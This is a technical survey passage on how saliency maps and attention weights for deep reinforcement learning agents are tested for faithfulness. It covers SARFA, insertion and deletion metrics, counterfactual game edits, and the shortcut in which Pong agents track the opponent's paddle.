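Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Explain Your Move* that the blur method and object masking highlight things that have nothing to do with the action. In one of their chess positions, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in this, but removing it makes White's position much worse, so both methods mark it as important.

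Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. The share of the chosen action â is

P(I) = exp(q(I, â)) / Σₐ exp(q(I, a))

The drop in this share, Δp = P(I) − P(I′), measures how specifically the perturbation hurts the chosen action. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the remaining ones before and after the perturbation, and measures how much they differ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It converts this into a similarity and combines the two quantities in a harmonic mean:

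K = 1 / (1 + KL)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is high only if both Δp and K are high. Implementations of SARFA should take K from the original paper, because the appendix to the 2021 preprint of the benchmark by Huber and colleagues omits the inversion and prints K as the divergence itself.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it chooses the first. The table shows three perturbations and their scores under each formula. The blur formula here uses Q-values instead of logits.

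| Perturbation | New Q-values | Occlusion | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| C | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 |

A lowers all three Q-values by 1, so the agent expects less from the state but prefers the first action by the same margin as before. B lowers only the first Q-value, also by 1, so the agent no longer prefers the first action to the second. Occlusion gives A and B the same score because it uses only the change in the chosen action's Q-value. The blur formula adds up the changes in all the Q-values and rates A three times as high as B. SARFA gives A a score of 0 because the actions' shares stay the same. For B, the first action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.422 and the other two keep their relative shares, so K is 1 and the score is 0.39. The misprinted K would make this score 0.

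C raises the second action's Q-value to 3, so the agent would switch to it. Occlusion misses this completely. Puri and colleagues intended SARFA to ignore such cases too. In their chess position, removing a certain black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the one Stockfish played, so they say the pawn should not be salient. But in C, K falls only to 0.85 while Δp rises to 0.41, so C gets the highest SARFA score of the three. That seems right if the user wants to know why the agent chose the first action over the second, since it would have taken the second without this feature.

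Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly with people. Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles when they saw SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from the blur method. This shows that SARFA highlighted pieces that matter in the puzzle, and that highlighting the wrong pieces can make players do worse. It doesn't show that the pieces SARFA highlighted determined Stockfish's choice.

### Randomising the weights

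*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) explains that nobody knows a deep network's true reason for an action, so saliency maps can't be checked against it. The paper proposes using an Atari console whose computation is fully known as a test case. For ordinary agents, researchers have to test the maps indirectly.

Huber and colleagues ran two such tests on occlusion, the blur method, RISE, LIME and SARFA. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output a Q-value for each action, on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. Each test used 1,000 states from each game.

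The first test was the weight randomisation of Adebayo and colleagues. Huber and colleagues randomised the weights of the output layer, then also those of the layer before it, and so on back to the first layer. After each step they made a new map and compared its pixel ranking, image structure and edge directions with those of the original. They repeated each comparison with the new map's sign reversed and kept the higher similarity, so that merely swapping positive and negative would not count as a difference. On these measures, pairs of random maps had average similarities between 0.01 and 0.04.

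Most of the methods depended on the learned weights, about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests on classifiers. LIME's maps kept nearly the same edges throughout, but the other two measures showed a clear change, so the edges probably persisted because the superpixels stayed the same.

The blur method did poorly because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious flaw because the output layer turns what the network has detected into a value for each action. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering each area with black instead of blurring it made hardly any difference. Scoring each location by the chosen action alone, as occlusion does, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

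They suggest that the original formula measures a general disturbance across all the outputs. The arithmetic supports this. A DQN's output layer multiplies the last hidden layer's activations, h, by a weight matrix, W. If a perturbation changes h by Δh, the blur formula gives ½‖WΔh‖². When the entries of W are independent random numbers, this is proportional on average to ‖Δh‖², so whatever disturbs the hidden layer most tends to get the highest score, with or without training. The change in one action's Q-value depends on a single row of W and can be large or small for the same amount of disturbance.

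### The insertion metric

The second test asks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really have the most effect on the output. Huber and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Replace the whole image with a filling.
2. Restore the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the image, and record the agent's output for the action being explained.
3. Restore the next 84, and continue until the image is complete.
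4. Plot the output against the number of restored pixels and measure the area under the curve.

A good map ranks the important pixels highest, so restoring pixels in that order makes the output rise quickly and the area under the curve large. Some researchers also use the reverse test, deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and checks whether the output falls quickly. Huber and colleagues left deletion out because it resembles how perturbation methods make their maps.

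They used two fillings. One was black, which makes objects disappear because it is close to the background colour of most Atari games. The other gave every pixel a random brightness. They also measured two outputs. The first was the action's Q-value divided by its value for the complete image, and the second was an estimate of the advantage, calculated as the action's Q-value minus the plain average of all the Q-values. In the worked example, this estimate is 1 for the original image and after perturbation A, but it falls to 1/3 after B or C. The Q-value version therefore mostly measures how highly the agent values the state, while the advantage version measures its preference for the action.

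Every perturbation method has settings, such as the size of the square. People often adjust them until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states from Ms. Pac-Man. Among those that took no more than three seconds per map, they chose the ones that did best on the insertion metric. The time limit ruled out occlusion with single pixels, which scored 6.76 on their combined measure but took 11 seconds. The version they used, with 2 × 2 squares, scored 2.33.

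The tuned versions of occlusion and SARFA both covered areas with black. Because these versions did badly when the metric's filling was random, Huber and colleagues also tested occlusion with grey squares and SARFA with blurring. The table gives the average area under the curve, and each row includes only the best of three LIME variants. Values can be compared only within a row.

| Game, output and filling | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | Blur method | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | RISE | LIME | Random map |
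|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, random | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, random | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
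| Breakout, Q-value, random | −0.72 | −0.83 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.80 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Breakout, advantage, random | −0.42 | 0.40 | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Breakout, Q-value, black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, random | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
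| Frostbite, advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Frostbite, Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value, random | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.39 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, random | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
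| Space Invaders, Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, a different method scores best in each of the four versions of the test, and the same four methods come top in both games. Occlusion's score depends heavily on the colour it uses. On Ms. Pac-Man's Q-values with black filling, occlusion scores 3.08 with black squares and 0.32 with grey ones, which is worse than a random map. With random filling, grey scores higher than black, probably because random brightness averages out to grey, so a grey square imitates it better. Each method does best when the test damages the image in the same way the method does. Blurring, which is supposed to avoid dependence on a colour, also did well only with random filling.

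The best method also depends on whether the map is meant to explain the advantage or the Q-value. With black filling, SARFA was the best guide to the advantage in every game except Breakout, while occlusion was much better for the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, Huber and colleagues found that the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score is a strong sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move, so changing it is a natural example of perturbation A.

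In the original comparison, before Huber and colleagues added the grey and blurred variants, random maps came first on the advantage with random filling in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Their lead was only 0.02 in both games, well within the sampling error because results vary so much between states, so these were ties. Even a tie with a random map is a bad result for a method that is supposed to find the important pixels. On Ms. Pac-Man's Q-values with random filling, random maps also beat every method in that comparison except RISE.

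Breakout is the exception to most of these patterns. LIME did best there in three of the four versions, but this game also had the largest variation between states. The blur method did not come first in any of the sixteen rows. Huber and colleagues tried its corrected formula only in the randomisation test, so the blur method might do better here with that correction.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can identify the most relevant region in general. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA with black covering can show which objects' presence affects the choice of action, and black occlusion can show which objects' presence affects the agent's assessment of the state. Even these results depend on how the agent reacts to mostly covered screens, which it never saw in training. Their agents sometimes gave a fully covered image a higher value than the real one, and strongly negative outputs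 for covered images caused some of the negative areas.

### Tests on newer agents

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) compared the same methods, except plain occlusion, in six environments. Two of the agents were DQNs, and the other four used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer algorithm that trains a policy directly. The paper also introduced VisionMask, a separate network that learns to produce a map for each action. The tests included insertion, deletion and what the paper calls accuracy, which is how often the agent still takes the same action after the parts of the image that the map marks as unimportant are faded out. All values are percentages.

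| Method | Accuracy, Super Mario (PPO) | Accuracy, highway driving (DQN) | Deletion, Ms. Pac-Man (lower is better) | Insertion, Ms. Pac-Man (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 77.8 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 82.5 | 26.2 | 45.7 |
| Blur method | 16.9 | 92.7 | 39.1 | 14.2 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 97.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.1 | 17.0 | 62.8 |

The ranking of the older methods changes with the environment. SARFA and the blur method are far behind RISE and LIME on Super Mario but ahead of them on highway driving. The PPO and DQN agents played different games, so the cause could be either the algorithm or the game. The ranking also changes with the test. On Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA is the best of the four older methods by deletion but nearly the worst by insertion. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found that, for image classifiers too, the methods that did best on deletion could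 do worst on insertion.

VisionMask leads in all four columns, but its training gives it an advantage. The training fades out parts of the image and rewards maps that preserve the agent's action, which is almost exactly what the accuracy test measures. RISE's high accuracy on Super Mario is also less impressive than it looks, because its maps are so uniform that they cover almost the whole image. The filling affects these scores too. When Zuo and colleagues changed VisionMask's filling on Super Mario from black to the game's background, its insertion score improved from 51.7 to 67.5, but its deletion score worsened from 16.8 to 20.4. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which deals with breast scans, lists the filling, the size of the altered regions and the output measured among the choices that affect such tests.

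None of these measures involves randomising the weights. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used a different approach to test whether maps depend on learning. They made maps for the same set of images throughout training, so any change had to come from the weights. To make the maps comparable, they added up the scores over each object. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games, using identical networks.

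In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% in DQN and the related QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in PPO and the similar A2C. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while PPO and A2C were hardly affected. Changing the colour of the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. The maps therefore reflected a learned difference that affected play when the bricks changed colour.

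Beylier and colleagues mainly used LRP, but plain gradients, smoothed gradients and the blur method gave the same contrast between the algorithms. The share of the total score given to each object varied more between methods. In a custom version of Pong, the other three methods put more than 60% of their total score on the background, and smoothed gradients exaggerated the importance of the bricks for PPO and A2C. Comparing two agents with the same method therefore seems safer than reading one agent's map alone, because a bias in the method is likely to affect both maps.

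Some of a saliency map's content doesn't come from learning, since an object can stand out just by being large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball received substantially more attention from the start, before the agent had learned anything.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to vision-language-action models, large networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) makes gradient-based maps for these models and tests the maps on 50 simulated tasks by altering parts of the image and measuring how much the robot's action changes. Its advantage over other methods disappears when nearly all of the image has been altered, as one would expect, because the map's ranking of image parts then no longer matters. A new problem with these models is that their image networks store information about the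 whole scene in patches where little is happening, such as plain background. A map can therefore correctly mark such a patch as important to the network even though the robot isn't reacting to anything at that spot.

All the insertion and deletion tests so far look at one decision at a time. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) runs both tests in a closed loop. It removes the highest-ranked blocks of input, or keeps only those, and lets the robot attempt the whole task again from the same starting point. Its ranking, based on complete attempts, did better on both tests than one based on the immediate change in the action. On its scale, removing the top blocks scored 0.81 for lost success, but keeping only those blocks scored 0.10 for recovered success. The robot needed the highest-ranked inputs but could rarely do the task with them alone.

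## Does an agent use an object because a saliency map highlights it?

A saliency map that depends on the learned weights and ranks the pixels correctly can still mislead, because people read more into it than a ranking of pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. A well-known trick is to clear one column, which opens a tunnel that lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and remove many bricks quickly. A map that highlights the tunnel does not by itself show that the agent has learned what a tunnel is and aims for it, though people may read it that way.

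### From a highlight to a claim

That conclusion adds two claims to what the map shows: that the agent has learned a concept, and that this concept produces a behaviour. In the 2020 conference paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen examined whether saliency maps justify such claims. They describe play as a causal chain. The game draws the screen from a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and bricks. The network turns the screen into scores for the actions, and the chosen action changes the state.

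Saliency methods intervene on the screen, for example by blurring part of it. But the claim about tunnels concerns the game's state, since it implies that the agent would aim elsewhere if the tunnel were elsewhere. Blurring can't test this, because it usually produces an image that the game could never draw and removes several things at once. The gap in the bricks is a tunnel, but it is also a dark area on the right of the screen and the place where the ball has recently been. Moving the tunnel shows which of these the agent responds to.

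Experimenters have to choose the change carefully. Mirroring the whole Breakout screen alters the state but preserves the tunnel, so an agent that understands tunnels should respond to the mirrored one. Teleporting the player in a maze game changes its distance to every enemy, so a different action afterwards could have many causes. The altered screen should be one the game could have drawn, but making it doesn't always require access to the game's code, because repainting the pixels could produce the same Breakout screens.

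Few researchers had run such tests. Atrey and colleagues found that 11 papers in a set of 90 used saliency maps as evidence about how agents behave. Those papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty went on to explain the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One untested claim was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance", because the highlight moved from the other cars to the mileage counter just before the agent reached its target. Another was that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it's hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this.

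The three exceptions show how simple a test can be. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen. They watched it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

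To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{objects X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

Filling in the three slots lets a researcher say in advance which result would count against the claim. The weights are fixed after training, so Atrey and colleagues reason that the saliency of X should stay similar when X appears in a different place but keeps the same meaning.

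### Three tests in edited games

They needed games whose state they could edit, so they used ToyBox, a set of re-created Atari games introduced in *ToyBox* (2018). It contains Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar. In Amidar, the player has to walk along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. A researcher can pause a ToyBox game at any point, export its state, change it and resume play (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *Toybox*, 2019).

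Atrey and colleagues watched agents trained with A2C play Breakout and Amidar, and wrote down three hypotheses that the saliency maps suggested. They tested each hypothesis with gradient, blur and object maps.

| Game | Salient objects | What the agent has supposedly learned | Resulting behaviour | Change to the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | To recognise a partly finished tunnel | It hits the ball towards the tunnel | Move the bricks sideways |
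| Amidar | Displayed score | To use the score as a guide across the board | It follows similar paths in each game | Falsify the score |
| Amidar | Enemies | To recognise enemies close to it | It avoids collisions | Move enemies nearer or farther away |

In the original frame, the paddle was on the right and the map strongly highlighted the tunnel. The highlight weakened when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. A tunnel might matter less when it is far from the paddle, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern did not return. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, not just on its being a tunnel or on its position relative to the ball and paddle.

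In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues falsified the score by resetting it to 0 every five to twenty steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, freezing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to that of a normal game. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so one accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other.

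Atrey and colleagues write that these correlations are insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in their appendix only the lowest correlation, for the frozen score, is insignificant. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because even a tiny correlation can be significant over a thousand time steps. Some of the correlation may also come from the method. When an agent died early, they kept its reward constant and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, so both departed from the normal game at the same time.

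They conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied very different results. This is right, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to choose its moves. The map highlighted the score, and falsifying the score harmed the agent's play. That would happen if the agent used the score to look up its next move, because it would keep relying on the false score. It would also happen if unfamiliar numbers merely disrupted the network, and the map can't distinguish between these two explanations.

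Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies were more salient when they were closer to the player, as they seemed to be in the saliency maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency in object maps was −0.275 for one of the five enemies, 0.119 for another, and close to zero for the other three. (The paper prints −0.298 for one of these three, enemy 2, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.0298.) When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

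For the blur maps, all five correlations in normal play were between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearby enemies did tend to be somewhat more salient, although the paper says there is no correlation for this method either. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations was still significant and negative, and it was weak (−0.126). Most of the pattern in normal play therefore came from something that tended to occur along with closeness, such as where on the board the player and the enemies usually met.

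### Is the map wrong, or the story about it?

The Breakout test relies on three assumptions: the map is faithful, the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, and an agent that recognises tunnels would produce similar maps for similar tunnels. The result shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

Suppose an agent has learned only to send the ball to the upper right, because that worked well in training. Changes to that part of the screen would affect its output, so a faithful map would highlight a tunnel there. If someone moved the tunnel to the left, a faithful map should change. Both maps would be correct, but a person who inferred from the first one that the agent aims for tunnels would be wrong.

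Tosch and colleagues found evidence of such behaviour in another Breakout agent, which they had trained with PPO. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, so that hitting the last one would complete a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit it. An agent that aimed at tunnels should do about equally well on the left and the right. This agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. It took about the same time to hit each of the other bricks. When Tosch and colleagues watched it play, it hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

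They found a similar problem in Amidar, where the enemies move in fixed loops. They started the enemies close to the player, changed how they moved, and removed the jump that lets the player get past them. The agent then died quickly under every movement rule except the one it had trained with. It had apparently memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. The distance to an enemy may hardly affect what such an agent does. If so, a faithful saliency map should show little connection with distance.

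The three case studies are therefore evidence against inferring an agent's concepts from a saliency map, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful to the network. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may divide up the game differently from a person. They recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses, which would be sound advice even if every map were faithful.

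Their Breakout and enemy experiments are also limited because they measured how the maps changed, but not where the agent hit the ball or whether it escaped. To test a claim about aiming or avoiding, researchers need to measure the agent's behaviour. Tosch and colleagues did this in their tunnel test without needing a saliency map.

Huber and colleagues also object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection of saliency maps both to form their hypotheses and to check them. This is fair to the Breakout study, which reports no measurements of how the maps changed. It is less fair to the Amidar studies, which measured average saliency inside boxes around the objects and compared it with rewards and distances. But people chose all three hypotheses by watching for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, and tested them on agents trained with a single algorithm. The results therefore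 show that a convincing story can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Huber and colleagues' own tests don't answer this either, because a map can rank pixels perfectly while its reader misunderstands how the agent uses them.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Two of the 46 claims, both from 2017, concern an agent playing Pong, a game with only three moving objects: the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the ball. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from their maps that the agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They suspected that it had overfitted to its particular opponent, but did not test this.

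*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a specific form of this problem in agents built so that people can read them directly. These agents take a list of objects and their positions, calculate relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

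The agent can use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested whether ordinary deep networks had learned the same shortcut. They made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as usual. PPO agents, which normally win easily, fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped by similar amounts. They also trained readable agents with the opponent removed from their inputs, and these played well in both versions, which shows that the game can be won without seeing the opponent.

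Hiding an object that was always present in training produces an off-distribution input, which might itself have caused the networks to fail. A second version of the game, LazyEnemy, reduces this worry. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The paddle stays visible but stands still, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is. The agents' performance dropped in this version too.

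The importance maps had not revealed the shortcut. For both PPO and DQN agents, they highlighted all three moving objects, as one would expect if the agents watched the ball and tried to send it past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call the faithfulness of such maps into question. But the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. The maps didn't show that the agents used the paddle as a stand-in for the ball's height, because a heatmap only gives each region a score. Viewers instead assumed that the agents watched the opponent in order to hit the ball past it. The agents may also use the ball itself, for example to time their movements, and hiding the opponent doesn't test that.

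Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree is a partial exception. Reading the tree first raised the suspicion of a shortcut, but they still needed altered games to confirm it in deep networks.

Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the original. In one, the cars on a road that the player has to cross stand still. They tested about 130 people on 15 games with one variation each. People scored higher on 13 of the variations, and much higher on 11 of those. Deep agents got much worse on most of them. Even IMPALA, the algorithm that coped best, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. A drop like this shows that the agent relied on something that the variation changed. Finding out what it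 relied on requires a narrower change, like the opponent that stands still.

### Measuring attention throughout training

Beylier and colleagues' *Attention Trajectories* addresses several of these criticisms by testing agents' behaviour as well as measuring saliency. In the Breakout experiment from the previous section, agents that attended strongly to the bricks failed when the bricks changed colour.

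Beylier and colleagues also looked for the cause of the agents' attention to the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse, while PPO and A2C don't. The researchers trained agents with buffers holding between 100 and 1,000,000 past steps. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60% with the larger buffers. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. There were only three agents per setting, but a change in training that shifts both attention to the bricks and sensitivity to their colour is better evidence than a striking saliency map of one agent.

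A second experiment used three custom versions of Pong. The first had one ball, the second added a ball that earned no points, and the third awarded points for hitting the extra ball too. Agents trained on the second version attended mainly to the ball that earned points, while those trained on the third attended more to the extra ball. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball they had attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents from the second version still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which matches the attention they still gave it.

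A third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agents controlling it relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm, and these agents attended significantly more to the buttons. When the comparison was repeated with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Both comparisons show what the new agents learned, but testing whether the original agents had memorised the positions would require moving the buttons and seeing whether those agents missed.

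The method can show when an agent's attention shifts during training, how that attention differs between algorithms or rewards, and which dependencies are worth testing. Beylier and colleagues state that attention measurements alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature. Someone also has to define the objects in advance, and scoring each object separately can obscure relations between objects, such as distances.

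*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), an earlier paper by part of the team, also measured which combinations of objects individual neurons responded to. Some neurons responded to a ball together with the agent's paddle, and others to a ball together with the opponent's. This is some evidence about how the agent relates objects, but it doesn't show what a neuron calculates from the two.

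The shortcut in Atari Pong depends on such a relation, the distance between the paddles. The custom games allow the same shortcut because their opponent always moves to the height of the first ball. An agent that goes for this ball may be watching the ball or following the opponent's paddle. The two-ball test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but keeping the opponent still while the ball approaches the agent would.

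## Do attention weights and internal activations show what an agent acts on?

A saliency map is inferred from how a network's output responds to the image, whereas attention weights and activations are numbers from inside the network. Attention weights, which only some networks have, set how much information the network takes from each part of its input. Activations are the values of the network's units as it processes an input. Both can seem to show what an agent acts on, because the network computes them on the way to its action.

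### How soft attention works

Soft attention is a weighted average of information from different places, with weights that the network calculates afresh for each input. Each location i has a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ, which are both lists of numbers. The value holds the information that the location can pass on, and the key is a kind of label for it. A query, q, represents what the network is looking for. The calculation has three steps:

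1. Compare the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives a score, eᵢ = q · kᵢ, which is high where the key matches the query.
2. Use the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).
3. Add up the values in proportion to their weights: answer = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

Attention weights are part of the network, and the agent could not act without them. Only interpreting them as an explanation is post hoc. They can be drawn over an image like a saliency map, but obtaining them doesn't require covering or blurring any of the input, so they avoid the problem of representing missing inputs.

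A location's influence on the agent's action depends on both its attention weight and the value that the weight multiplies. Reading the weights alone as an explanation leaves out the values. Suppose a lander with a camera gives the landing pad a weight of 0.9 and a boulder a weight of 0.1. At full weight, the pad's value would add 0.1 to the score for firing the main engine, and the boulder's would add 5. The pad then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the boulder contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An attention map would show the pad as bright and the boulder as dim, even though the boulder contributes more than five times as much to the score.

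Removing each object in turn gives yet another ranking. The score is 0.59 with both objects present. Without the boulder, all the weight goes to the pad and the score falls to 0.1. Without the pad, all the weight goes to the boulder and the score rises to 5. The pad adds little to the score itself, but its large weight leaves little weight for the boulder. So the boulder contributes more to the score, but removing the pad changes the score more, and the weights alone don't show either.

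### Agents with an attention bottleneck

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built Atari agents in which all visual input passes through attention. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, sends four queries to this grid and receives four answers. Each answer is a sum over all 540 locations, so the keys and values need position codes to preserve information about where things are.

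The agents, trained by RL, had a median score of 407% of human level across 57 games, compared with 285% for a non-recurrent agent without the bottleneck. The attention maps suggested several strategies. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent attended to two spots that moved with its ship, one on either side, and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them.

In one of three checks on the maps, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agents play four games. Scores did not fall, so the agents could do without the places they hardly attended to. This is a closed-loop test, but it doesn't show that larger weights mean more influence. The boulder's weight of 0.1 is more than a tenth of the pad's, so the test would not set it to zero.

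In another test, they pasted a picture of a fish into the frames of Seaquest, on a side where none appears at that point in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish was not a real object in the game, so it did not disappear, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent could react to a fish in an unfamiliar place, but they illustrate it with one sequence and give no success rate.

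They also made saliency maps of the same agent with the blur method. In Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency map for the action matched one of the four attention maps, and the one for the predicted return matched another, which followed paths further ahead in the maze. All four answers feed both outputs, so a viewer could not have told from the attention weights alone which output each attention map mainly served.

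The comparison also showed that adding attention changes the agent. Without the attention bottleneck, the agent's predicted return depended mostly on the displayed score. An attention map explains the agent that contains the attention module, and it may be wrong about an ordinary agent playing the same game.

The attention maps are blurred because the layers before attention mix information from neighbouring locations. The layer sizes that Mott and colleagues give imply that each grid location depends on a patch of about 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame, although the locations are only 8 pixels apart. The first recurrent layer also passes information between neighbours from one time step to the next, so after several steps a location can hold information about an object some distance away. A bright spot therefore shows which grid location the network read from, but not where on the screen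 the information came from.

The other feature is that the network choosing the actions keeps its own memory of earlier frames. An agent that saw an enemy ten steps ago could dodge it now without attending to it again, and the current map would not show why it moved. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't necessarily explain a decision fully.

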